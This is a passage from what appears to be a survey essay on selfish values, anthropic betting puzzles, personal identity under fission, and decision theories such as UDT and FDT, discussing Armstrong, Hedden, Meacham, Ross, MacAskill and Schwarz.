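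Armstrong replied that she should average over all 100 people, or allow for how much more likely she was to hear "heads" if the coin had landed heads. Either correction gives 99 cents. The second works because all 100 people exist whichever way the coin lands, so each can ask how likely she was to hear "heads". In the incubator, a person would have to ask how likely she was to exist, and it is unclear who could have had that chance before anyone existed.

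### The gnome in the cell

Beluga's answer was to put someone there in advance. Each cell contains a gnome before the toss, and the gnome adopts the aims of any human who appears in its cell. Since the gnome exists in any case, it can treat the arrival of a human as ordinary evidence. It doesn't know whether it is in the cell that the machine fills on heads or the one that stays empty, so there are four equally likely cases. If humans pay x, the results for a gnome whose human would be selfish are:

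| | Cell filled on heads | Cell empty on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | −x | 0 |
| Coin lands tails | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The expected value of advising the human to buy is

0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

so the gnome recommends paying up to 2/3. The human knows nothing that the gnome doesn't, and the gnome wants what she wants. Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore its advice.

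The same method seems to fail for a total utilitarian. On tails, both humans' gains now count:

0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.25x

The gnome would recommend paying up to 80 cents. But if everyone buys at 75 cents, one person loses 75 cents on heads and two people gain 25 cents each on tails. The average loss is 12.5 cents per toss, which a total utilitarian would want to avoid.

The trouble comes from the zero, which arises because on heads the gnome in the empty cell has no human to adopt aims from, so it doesn't care that the human next door is losing x. A total utilitarian cares about that loss whether or not she exists herself, so the zero becomes −x. This gives 1 − 1.5x, and the highest price is 2/3 again.

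### Caring only about worlds you are in

The general distinction comes from the LessWrong commenter lackofcheese, in *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies*. Any way of valuing worlds, F, has an indexical version, IF, where IF(w) equals F(w) if you exist in world w and 0 if you don't. For example, an ordinary total utilitarian cares about everyone's money in every world, while an indexical total utilitarian cares about it only in worlds that contain her.

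In the next table, the machine is equally likely to fill either cell on heads, so the first two possibilities have probability 1/4 each. Tails has probability 1/2.

| Values | Heads, and only the other person exists | Heads, and only you exist | Tails, and you both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −x | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Total, if you exist | 0 | −x | 2(1 − x) | 4/5 |
| Average | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
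| Average, if you exist | 0 | −x | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 0 | −x | 1 − x | 2/3 |

So 4/5 is the right price for someone with indexical total values, though few people probably have them. The table also shows the weakness in Armstrong's comparison. His selfish person matches an average utilitarian in every world where she exists, but not in a heads world where only the other person exists. Armstrong acknowledged in the discussion that he had compared the two only assuming that they existed.

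The zeros in the table are a convention. As lackofcheese notes, any constant would give the same prices, because buying a ticket doesn't affect whether the buyer exists. If it did, a selfish buyer would have to decide how good or bad a world without her would be, and ordinary selfishness gives little guidance about that.

Even an unselfish gnome who cares about both cells can reverse its preference. Before the toss, it doesn't want humans to buy at 75 cents. When a human appears in its cell, the probability of tails rises to 2/3. If the gnome still assumes that both humans will get the same advice, buying is now worth 1/3 × (−75) + 2/3 × 50, or about 8 cents. The response from lackofcheese, like UDT's in the counterfactual mugging, is to count what a linked decision does in every world it affects, including worlds that the evidence has ruled out. The gnome then still counts the case where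 its own cell is empty, and still recommends a price limit of 2/3.

### Is the person in this cell me?

UDT's utility function can't refer to "me", so lackofcheese writes the selfish person's utility as the money in a particular cell, cell B. This turns indexical selfishness into selfishness towards a fixed person, the occupant of cell B. Playing devil's advocate, Beluga objected that a selfish person doesn't care about the occupant of cell B unless she is that occupant. If the coin had landed the other way, someone else might have been in the cell, and being in the same cell wouldn't make that person her.

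Beluga's egoist would still pay in the counterfactual mugging, because the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails share an earlier self. People created in the incubator have no such connection, so this egoist sees no reason to treat the possible occupants of one cell as a single person, and would pay only up to 1/2.

In reply, lackofcheese distinguished two ways to be selfish when you don't know which cell you are in. On tails, two people might be you, and you could either add their gains or average them. Adding gives a limit of 2/3, and averaging gives 1/2. But if you average, your limit will rise to 2/3 as soon as you learn your cell, whichever cell it is. Before then, you would refuse a ticket at 55 cents even though you know you will want it once you learn your cell.

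This pattern can produce a sure loss. Suppose a trader pays her 55 cents for her promise to pay $1 if the coin landed tails, which is a good deal at her current odds. The trader then tells her which cell she is in and offers to cancel the promise for 65 cents. She now values the cancellation at about 67 cents, so she accepts and loses 10 cents however the coin landed.

Armstrong answered that this person doesn't have a proper utility function over worlds. She averages over the people who might be her, but once she learns who she is, she stops counting the heads world where only the other person exists. Someone who counts a loss in that world as much as her own can keep her limit at 1/2 after learning her cell, if she treats her choice as linked to the one the other person would have made. The argument therefore rules out one way of reaching 1/2, and lackofcheese agreed that it didn't apply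 to everyone who pays 1/2.

### What the gnome assumes

Armstrong also doubted that adding gnomes leaves the problem unchanged. Suppose each gnome adopts the aims of the nearest human. On heads, the gnome in the empty cell now cares about the human next door, so the sum becomes

0.25(−x) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − x

and the recommended limit falls to 1/2. If the gnome in the empty cell hates the human next door instead, it gains x whenever that human loses x. The two heads cases cancel out, and the gnomes recommend buying at any price below $1. Armstrong had changed only the attitude of a gnome that has no human to advise.

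Beluga replied that a selfish person should follow a gnome's advice only if the gnome shares her aims in worlds where she exists and is indifferent in worlds where she doesn't. The condition is sensible, but it assumes what the argument seemed to prove. The gnome recommends 2/3 to someone who already doesn't care about worlds without her, and gives her no reason not to care.

Another of Armstrong's arguments for 1/2 depends on the same point. He sometimes thought of selfishness as half total utilitarianism and half hatred of the other person. On tails, a hater's own gain and the other person's gain cancel out, leaving only the possible loss on heads, which is worth −0.5x. Averaging this with the total utilitarian's 1 − 1.5x gives 0.5 − x, so the limit is 1/2. But if the hater also enjoys the other person's loss in a heads world where the hater doesn't exist, buying is worth 0 to the hater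 at every price, so the average becomes 0.5 − 0.75x and the limit 2/3.

### Jack and Roger

In October 2014, Armstrong accepted that the argument for 2/3 was solid but denied that every selfish person had to follow it. He removed the gnomes and had the machine create two people, Jack and Roger, on tails, but only one of them on heads. If Jack is indifferent to the world where only Roger exists, he makes the same calculation as the gnome and pays up to 2/3.

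Armstrong thought the names made this reasoning look more compelling than it was. Jack and Roger are exactly alike, so Jack might see no real difference between a heads world that contains him and one that contains an identical copy. Armstrong compared this to learning that your friend is a perfect copy and the original never existed, which might not change how you treat him. On this view, Jack's sum is 0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x), and he pays up to 1/2.

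Armstrong called the first version of Jack thirder-selfish and the second halfer-selfish, because they bet like people who give heads a probability of one third and one half, respectively. They differ only in how they value the outcome where the coin lands heads and Roger alone exists and buys a ticket. The thirder values it at 0, and the halfer at −x. Jack could also give Roger's loss a weight s between 0 and 1. His limit is then 2/(3 + s), which is 4/7 when s is one half.

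Both versions of Jack have a consistent utility for every possible world. They also agree about the worlds where people ordinarily use the word "selfish", in which each person has one future and changes slowly. Armstrong concluded that everyday selfishness is only part of a utility function, and that people can extend it to stranger worlds in more than one way. He thought the question of what a selfish person should pay was badly posed until someone specified her values in those worlds. By 2017, he was calling the kind of selfishness that gives 2/3 "physical" and the kind that gives 1/2 "psychological".

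He treats personal identity in the same way. You can turn any theory of identity into a set of values by caring about exactly the people it counts as you. In one example, a young student pays a library fine, a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers being the lawyer but not the student. A theory that bases identity on memory has a problem here, because if the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, then the student must also be the old woman. But the student can care about all three, while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer. These values may be inelegant, but they are consistent.

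The name "psychological" selfishness is somewhat misleading. Parfit's Relation R requires a causal link, and if only Roger exists, he has inherited nothing from Jack. Someone could therefore think a replica on Mars is as good as survival and still not care what Roger pays. In the discussion of Armstrong's reply, lackofcheese also asked why a selfish person should value the closest substitute only when she doesn't exist, and what she would do if two substitutes were equally close. Armstrong answered that he was describing a possible set of values and didn't claim that anyone should have them.

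Another commenter pointed out that two ways of extending a concept to new cases need not be equally good. People who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree when they first see a penguin, but one answer could still be best. If there is a best way to extend selfishness to these cases, it is probably the thirder's, because selfish people rarely care how things would have gone for somebody else if they themselves had never existed.

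### Ambiguous or incoherent?

The dispute over the ticket mostly shows that "selfish" is ambiguous when a person might not have existed. The thirder and the halfer have different utility functions, and each function gives a definite price for the ticket and satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The ticket also creates no conflict of interest between the two people who exist if the coin lands tails, since each pays with her own money and both win.

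The thirder does not reverse her plan in Dai's Room 1 case. She might be either person, and the four combinations of who she is and how the coin lands are equally likely. A plan to buy the heads ticket for x in Room 1 is worth 0.25(1 − x) + 0.25(−x), so she plans to pay up to 1/2, and she will still pay that much when she learns which room she is in. The reversal in Dai's case came from the way Armstrong's selfish person averaged over rooms.

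In other choices, the two people's interests conflict. In the copying case, for example, the chooser could take 1 unit or give the other person 2. Deciding between 1/2 and 2/3 for the ticket does not prevent that reversal.

In his 2014 reply, Armstrong concluded from conflicts of this kind that most indexical kinds of selfishness are unstable. He suggested that an agent could avoid the problem by making binding commitments, by caring equally about all its copies or, if it follows CDT, by switching to UDT. He allowed an exception for someone who regards her past and future selves as strangers and cares nothing about them. Such a person would die quickly, but by her own values she would have no reason to change.

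## 2010 to 2015: whether rationality depends on being the same person over time

Armstrong's exception was for someone who cares nothing about her past and future selves. Most people do care about them, and many also think that rationality requires their choices today to be consistent with their own choices last week, but not with a stranger's. The complaint against the egoist who faces copying relies on something like this, because it faults her for disagreeing with someone who wakes up the next morning. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden denied that rationality imposes any such requirement on a person's beliefs at different times, and in his book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) he extended the denial to preferences and actions.

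### A person as a group of people

A time-slice is a person at one moment. For the purpose of judging rationality, Hedden treats a person over time as something like a group of people. He defends two principles. Under Synchronicity, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times. Your past can still matter through the traces it has left in your present mind, such as memories. Under Impartiality, your beliefs about what you think at other times should influence you just as your beliefs about what other people think do. (This has nothing to do with impartial values, and a complete egoist could satisfy it.)

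Hedden discusses an apparent counterexample to the view that rationality doesn't depend on being the same person over time. Frank, a physicist, adopts three different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and lunch without learning anything new. He seems irrational, while a conference of physicists who hold the same variety of views doesn't. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same. If the physicists shared all their evidence, including their memories and background knowledge, rationality would require them to agree too. This explanation depends on the controversial claim that a body of evidence supports only one state of belief.

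His main argument uses fission. Pre enters a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and builds two duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. According to conditionalization, the standard rule for changing one's beliefs, someone who learns E should adopt the credence

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

P₀ is her old credence function and P₁ her new one. The rule ties Lefty's credences to Pre's only if they are the same person; otherwise, she may start from any reasonable credences. But when Lefty learns something in Los Angeles, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence without first deciding whether she is Pre.

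One could rewrite the rule in terms of Parfit's Relation R. Hedden objects that Relation R comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how an earlier self's credences could bind you only partly. He also asks why psychological continuity with someone should bind you to her credences at all, since that continuity is not usually evidence about the matter in question.

He also gives an argument based on memory. A coin toss sends you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, and on arrival the guardians replace any memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose you went by the mountains. You were certain of your route while travelling and learn nothing new about it when you arrive, so conditionalization requires you to stay certain. Yet you would have the same memory if you had come by sea, so your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to one half.

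These arguments are convincing about belief, because beliefs should follow the evidence no matter who holds them. They are harder to apply to desire, because whether Lefty is Pre may be what a selfish Pre cares about. Hedden's view allows her to care about this but denies that rationality requires her to favor her own future. It therefore conflicts with the Self-interest Theory, which Parfit attacked, but not with selfishness itself. Evidence also seems less able to settle whose pleasure a person should want than which interpretation of quantum mechanics she should believe. If it can't, Hedden has a weaker case against a Frank whose desires, rather than beliefs, change several times in a morning.

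### Prisoners of one's own choices

The usual reason for requiring consistency over time is that inconsistent people lose money. Hedden devotes a chapter of his book to what he calls the Diachronic Tragedy Argument, and the article works through a version of it about belief. You give E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.75 conditional on E. But if you learn that E is true, you will give H a probability of only 0.65. A bookie pays you a cent to take Bets 1 and 2 now. If you learn that E is true, he pays you another cent to take Bet 3.

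| | E is false | E and H are true | E is true, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | $25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | $5 | $5 |
| Bet 3 | not offered | −$35 | $65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each offer is fair by the credences you have when you hear it, so the extra cent makes it worth accepting. But whatever happens, you lose $5, minus the extra cent or two.

Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between your earlier and later selves. If E is true, your earlier self expects Bet 3 to lose an average of $10, and your later self expects the first two bets to lose an average of $5. Each would like the other to refuse, but neither gains by refusing her own bets. When two prisoners both defect and end up worse off, people don't usually call either one irrational. Calling the two selves irrational assumes that they must act as a team, which Hedden denies. In his view, rationality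 governs single decisions and not sequences of them, because nobody can carry out a sequence without the cooperation of her later selves.

Prisoners don't care about each other, whereas people usually care about their later selves. Hedden answers that this concern should show up in a person's present preferences, so no further rule against losing to oneself is needed. In any case, the two selves in the betting example want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it.

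In the copying case, by contrast, the egoist and the chooser agree about how the world is but want different people to have the pleasure. If Hedden is right, the chooser who takes 1 unit for herself is no more irrational than a stranger who does the same, and the egoist who wants to force her to give is no more irrational than anyone else who wants to control a stranger. The egoist can also avoid the trader by foreseeing that the chooser will buy a release. Foresight doesn't help the bettor, because her first two bets pay the same whatever she does later.

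This defends the egoist against the charge of irrationality, but she still has a motive to change her values before the machine runs, because she can want to prevent a later choice without thinking it would be irrational.

### Satan's apple and the Binding Principle

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had suggested another excuse, that some agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece's utility equals its size. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) examined what follows from their suggestion.

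Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so under both CDT and EDT Eve should take each piece in turn. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, though she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself at the start, she could commit under either rule to taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping, which would give her nearly the whole apple and let her stay in Eden.

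Meacham states the excuse as the Binding Principle: if a decision rule has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the rule. Under this principle, what happens to Eve wouldn't count against either CDT or EDT. The principle would also affect the argument that EDT must be better because its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem.

Arntzenius had answered that argument with a case in which followers of EDT lose money. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she reasons that she would rather win $2 than $1, and rather lose $1 than $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses about $7 over the series.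 If she follows CDT, she ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and makes about $7.

If the follower of EDT could bind herself before hearing from the predictor, she would back the Yankees too, so the Binding Principle excuses her loss. The principle doesn't help CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the agent was born. No commitment the agent makes could then affect the contents of the box, so a follower of CDT would still take both boxes.

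Meacham also asks when a decision rule recommends itself, a question close to that of reflective consistency. He sets aside agents who expect their values to change, because someone who cares about happiness now but expects to care only about money later has a reason to constrain her later self whatever rule she follows. This makes the copying case hard to classify. If the chooser has new values, the egoist's wish to bind her is not evidence against the decision rule. But on Lewis's way of representing selfishness, the chooser has kept her utility function over centred worlds and has only learned who she is. The rule then fails to recommend itself, and the Binding Principle would excuse the failure, since an egoist who could bind the chooser would do so.

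Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be fine in a different situation. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody thinks that excuses a rule that leads people who aren't omniscient to choose badly.

It would be unfair to blame a rule for a disaster that no rule could avoid without binding. But Meacham has a rule that avoids this one, "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It scores each strategy S, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, by

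CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here ic(w : S) is her initial credence in world w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is her initial utility for w. The rule resembles UDT. It permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces even though nothing binds her to that plan.

Meacham doesn't apply the rule to copying. If the "initial" credences are those from the night before, the chooser gives, as the egoist wanted. But Meacham finds it more attractive to use the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence. An indexically selfish agent with no evidence wouldn't know which person she was. If she thought she was equally likely to be anyone, she would favor a strategy of giving up 1 unit whenever a stranger would gain 2. The rule would then make her act as if she had impartial values, which is far more than the egoist wanted.

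### Plans and trains of thought

Unlike Meacham's rule, Michael Bratman's 1987 planning theory depends on Eve having made plans. It treats an intention as a commitment that a person should not reconsider without good reason, partly because people can't constantly deliberate about everything. Meacham notes that if Eve has planned to stop at a certain piece, a theory like this requires her to stop there, while his own only permits it. Hedden is not persuaded, and compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful but which nobody is irrational for lacking.

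If plans deserve respect because they help people achieve their ends, Bratman's planning theory gives an indexically selfish chooser no reason to carry out her plan to give. She remembers intending to give, but giving doesn't serve her ends. The theory is more persuasive when someone drops a plan out of laziness but still wants what it was for.

In *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), Podgorski objected that much of what we call rational or irrational takes time. If someone adding a long column of figures carries a digit wrongly, the mistake is in how she got from one step to the next, and it may not show in any single moment of her thinking. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden replied that Podgorski's cases were unconvincing, but he allowed that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

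Even if Podgorski is right, his point gives little reason to think the reversal is irrational, because rational requirements over time need not depend on personal identity. For example, if the machine copies someone halfway through her sum, both people who wake can finish it correctly, whichever of them is her.

A more awkward problem for Hedden is that requirements at a single moment also depend on identity. It is irrational for one agent to believe both P and not-P, but not for two agents to disagree about P. *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* considers cases in which it is unclear whether there is one agent or more. If unclear cases are a reason to give up requirements over time, they seem an equally good reason to give up the ban on contradictory beliefs. Hedden answers that there are vastly more agents than we thought. This may save the ban, but it makes his case against personal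 identity look less like common sense.

### Ten years of torture or nine and a half

Hedden leaves open what a selfish person should want for the people she divides into. Jacob Ross argues in *Divided We Fall* (2014) that every theory of personal identity gives unacceptable answers if people have a basic concern for their own future existence and well-being. Noonan reconstructs the argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (2023) and defends Lewis's theory against it.

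Clive's life has been nothing but torture, and he must choose between two operations. In the single operation, surgeons keep one half of his brain, chosen by a coin toss, and replace the other half with a duplicate. One person wakes and suffers ten more years of torture. In the double operation, each half goes to a different person, with a duplicate of the missing half. Lefty and Righty both wake, and a coin toss decides which of them suffers ten years and which suffers nine. The argument then runs:

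1. Clive has no important reason to prefer the double operation, which only adds a second person whose life is not worth living.
2. If Clive has a basic concern for his own future, a lower expected amount of torture is an important reason to prefer an operation.
3. In the single operation, Clive can expect ten years of torture.
4. If he survives the double operation, he can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 years, whichever person he is.
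5. So Clive does have an important reason to prefer the double operation, which contradicts the first step.

Theories on which fission ends Clive's existence do no better, because he could then escape torture altogether by dividing.

Noonan rejects the fourth step. On Lewis's theory, if the double operation takes place, two people have shared Clive's body all along, and before the operation neither can think about himself apart from the other. Each knows that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither can wonder which he will be, so nobody faces an expected 9.5 years of torture.

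This is consistent, but it would also prevent the egoist in the copying case from saying that she has an even chance of being the chooser. Her preference would still reverse if she wanted what was best for "us", since 2 units are better than 1.

Clive could also avoid Ross's conclusion by adding the two futures together instead of averaging them. The double operation would then count as 19 years of torture and the single one as 10, so he would choose the single one. But adding gives odd results when life is good. Someone who adds would rather become two people with six happy years each than remain one person with ten, although neither of the two would live as long.

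Ross has a second argument, based on five claims about what would have happened if Clive had chosen differently.

1. Anyone who chooses a single operation survives it.
2. Whoever wakes from a single operation already existed when Clive made the choice.
3. If Clive divides, Lefty would also have existed if Clive had chosen to keep only the left half.
4. If Clive divides, Lefty would not have existed if Clive had chosen to keep only the right half.
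5. Anyone who chooses to keep only the left half would also have existed if he had chosen to keep only the right half.

The five claims are hard to accept together. The third implies that Lefty would have existed if Clive had kept only the left half. The first two imply that Lefty would be the person choosing in that case, so the fifth implies that he would also have existed if Clive had kept only the right half. This contradicts the fourth. Ross argues that anyone who believes in basic self-concern but rejects any of the five claims will have to accept a reason that nobody should accept.

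Noonan rejects the fourth claim, which Ross defends by comparing two cases. In the first, a person divides, and Lefty then suffers nine years of torture and Righty ten. In the second, a right-half operation is followed by one person suffering ten years. If Lefty would have been that person, he has a selfish reason to be glad of the division. Yet compared with the operation, the division only adds nine years of torture to the world. Noonan replies that Lefty does have this reason once he has woken up and can think about himself alone, because nine years are better than ten.

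That seems right about a selfish Lefty. But on Noonan's own account, nobody had a selfish reason before the operation to prefer the division. Self-interest in this form withstands Ross's argument only if it allows preferences to reverse when people divide.

### A hundred people with one slice of pie

Impartial values avoid the reversal because they give both copies the same aims. But someone who wants to help everyone equally has to know how many people she is helping. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015), combine Lewis's theory with the common moral assumptions that we ought to produce as much well-being as possible and that we measure it by adding up or averaging the welfare of persons.

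Six diners are sharing a pie cut into six equal slices. The first slice gives a diner 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. They are about to take a slice each when one of them announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right, a hundred people already share her body. If she gets the whole pie, the other five diners lose 160 units in total, but the hundred people gain 3,100. The average also rises, from 32 units per person to 60. (Briggs and Nolan give lower averages, but their figures also favor giving her the pie.) The result is the same even if everyone has forgotten the pie by the time she divides.

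They also describe a case in which dividing makes people worse off. You have a week to live after a long and happy life, and a machine can divide you. The two resulting people would die when you would have died, but they would be in pain, so each life as a whole would be slightly more than half as good as yours would have been. Together, the two lives would contain more well-being than your undivided life, so someone who maximises total well-being must divide you, then divide both of the resulting people, and so on until their lives are barely worth living.

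This resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one. Briggs and Nolan think their version may be worse in one way. Parfit's huge population includes people who would not otherwise have existed, and who arguably gain by existing. But without the division in Briggs and Nolan's case, each of the resulting people would plausibly have been the one undivided person, and would have been much better off.

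Lewis offers a way of counting that treats people who share a stage as one for as long as they share it, so only six people share the pie. Briggs and Nolan reply that a maximiser wants to make the world better across all times, and she can't learn how from a method for counting people at one time. They think it more promising to measure the welfare of person-stages instead of persons. The stage at the table would then count once, however many people it belonged to. The drawback is that two lives with equally happy stages would be equally good, even if one went from misery to contentment and the other from contentment to misery. Defenders could deny that the order matters, or say that how well a stage is doing depends partly on the stages connected to it.

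Register (2023) offers another way to decide who counts. In *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, he argues that each of us matters because each is the object of a pattern of self-concern, and he uses this to solve moral problems about person-like beings that overlap with us. If the diner has only one such pattern before she divides, she might get only one slice. But this would mean giving no weight at dinner to the self-concern of the hundred people who will leave the hospital, and on Lewis's theory those people are already there.

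Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* raises a related difficulty for views on which our obligations can depend on whether the people we affect already exist, or would exist whatever we did. Whether someone already exists can depend on who is identical to whom, so on these views a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who is about to divide might first have to settle whether the people who wake will be new people.

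## 2017 to 2019: functional decision theory and the case of the bomb

Under Meacham's rule, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, even when nothing binds her. Functional decision theory (FDT) often recommends the same action. An agent who cares about everyone might accept a loss under such a rule because somebody else gains. But the agents in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples mostly want money or survival for themselves, so it is less clear why they should accept a loss.

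### A rule that leaves values alone

Yudkowsky and Soares use a single expected utility formula for EDT, CDT and FDT. The utility function can assign any numbers to outcomes, as long as the sum stays finite, so selfish and altruistic agents alike can follow FDT or CDT. The three theories differ only in how probable they take each outcome to be if the agent chose a given act. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the philosopher James Joyce, who held that decision theories are not "competing theories of value" but differ on the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts.

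Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also assume that an agent already has a utility function when she starts to deliberate. In their version of the twin dilemma, both twins rank "I defect and she cooperates" highest. This is a first-person ranking of the kind that centred worlds represent, and under FDT both twins should still cooperate.

So FDT doesn't officially require altruism. But the twin dilemma is an easy case for a selfish agent. She compares a world where both twins cooperate with one where both defect, and the twins receive equal amounts in each, so she never has to give anything up for her twin or work out which twin she is.

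FDT also treats observations much as UDT does. When an FDT agent sees that a box is full, she uses the observation to identify the output she is choosing, which is her procedure's output for the input "the box is full". A prediction made yesterday may depend on that same output, so she may give weight to a possibility in which the box is empty, even though she can see the money.

### Paying the driver

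In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise is sincere. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent reaches the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so she refuses under both CDT and EDT. The driver can usually tell that she would refuse, and so leaves her in the desert. She pays under FDT. A payer's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while a refuser's is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

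Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act in advance, it is also rational to act as though you had. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted.

The payment benefits the woman in the desert at the expense of the woman in the city. But the woman in the city would almost certainly not have got there if she were the kind of person who refuses to pay, so she can at least see that being the kind who pays has been good for her.

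### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill presents his case *Bomb*, which lacks this consolation. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, you are the only person left in the universe, and you know that nobody will ever predict your actions again.

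Under CDT and EDT, you pay the $100 and live. Under FDT, you take Left, because if your procedure's output were "Left", the simulation's output would also have been "Left", so there would almost certainly be no bomb and you would save $100.

Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars. A policy of taking Left even if you see a bomb there costs you D with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise costs nothing. A policy of taking Right if you see a bomb costs you $100 almost every time. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is above 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Before the prediction, most people would probably prefer the Left policy, since they run far larger risks of death to save far less money, but by the time you choose, you have read the note.

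MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will get you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. MacAskill argues that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well, in reply to the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain about a bomb.

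Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this kind, replied in the comments that the person who takes Left and burns is like a gambler who has just lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor. The gambler may complain, but the bet was still a good one. He argues that a decision problem includes the process that puts agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything that process might produce. If MacAskill had said only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right.

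The comparison is fair as a defense of the policy, but it is less convincing as advice to the person in front of the boxes, because the gambler can't take her bet back, whereas you can still take Right. Demski could answer that the predictor leaves a bomb precisely for agents who would take Right at this point. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT similarly, stressing that the prediction and the choice depend on the same procedure. That explains why people who take Left usually face no bomb, but in this case there is already a bomb in Left.

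If you are certain that you are not the simulation, taking Left benefits no one who exists, because the $100 goes to versions of you in histories that didn't happen. Impartial values wouldn't change this, since an altruist who considered only the actual world would also take Right. As in the counterfactual mugging, the recommendation to take Left depends on giving weight to possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

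MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and agents separately. Under what he calls global CDT, taking Right can be the correct act even if it is better to be the sort of person who takes Left. Yudkowsky and Soares would find this split unattractive, because they expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. But the split accurately describes the conflict in Bomb, where you benefit from being disposed to take Left until the prediction is made, and then from taking Right.

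### Procreation

The second place where your procedure runs doesn't have to be a model of you. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), with a counterexample called Procreation.

Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against procreating, there is a significant chance that you wouldn't exist. You would much rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child.

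For illustration, let a happy life be worth 10 to you, a miserable one 8 and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that you wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against procreating. Under FDT, procreating is worth 8 and refusing is worth 10(1 − p), so you procreate if p is above 0.2. Under CDT, your existence doesn't depend on your choice, so refusing is worth 10 and you refuse.

The value of never existing matters here, although it didn't for the incubator ticket. If you thought never existing was no worse than a miserable life, refusing would be worth at least 10(1 − p) + 8p, which is never less than 8. FDT would then have no reason to recommend procreating.

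It is hard to say whose interests the recommendation is meant to serve. You already exist, and would still exist if you refused. If your father made himself miserable by having you, he isn't helped by your having a child. The child might be glad to exist, and an altruist might procreate for the child's sake, but the child's welfare plays no part in the FDT argument. If the child later faces the same choice and follows FDT, she will be miserable too.

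Some readers replied that the case is impossible. They argued that your father could have had your reason for procreating only if his own existence had depended on his father making the same choice, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor would have had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he had claimed only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice. This makes the case possible as a description of your beliefs, although if you thought it through, you might well stop believing that your father's choice was the same as yours.

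Another reader objected to Schwarz's claim that FDT agents have worse lives in Procreation than CDT agents. The reader argued that the two face different payoffs, because only the FDT agent shares a decision rule with her father. If the CDT agent's father had also followed CDT, he would have chosen not to have children, and she would probably not exist. This is a good reply to the claim about who does better, but it doesn't give an existing person any reason to make her life miserable.

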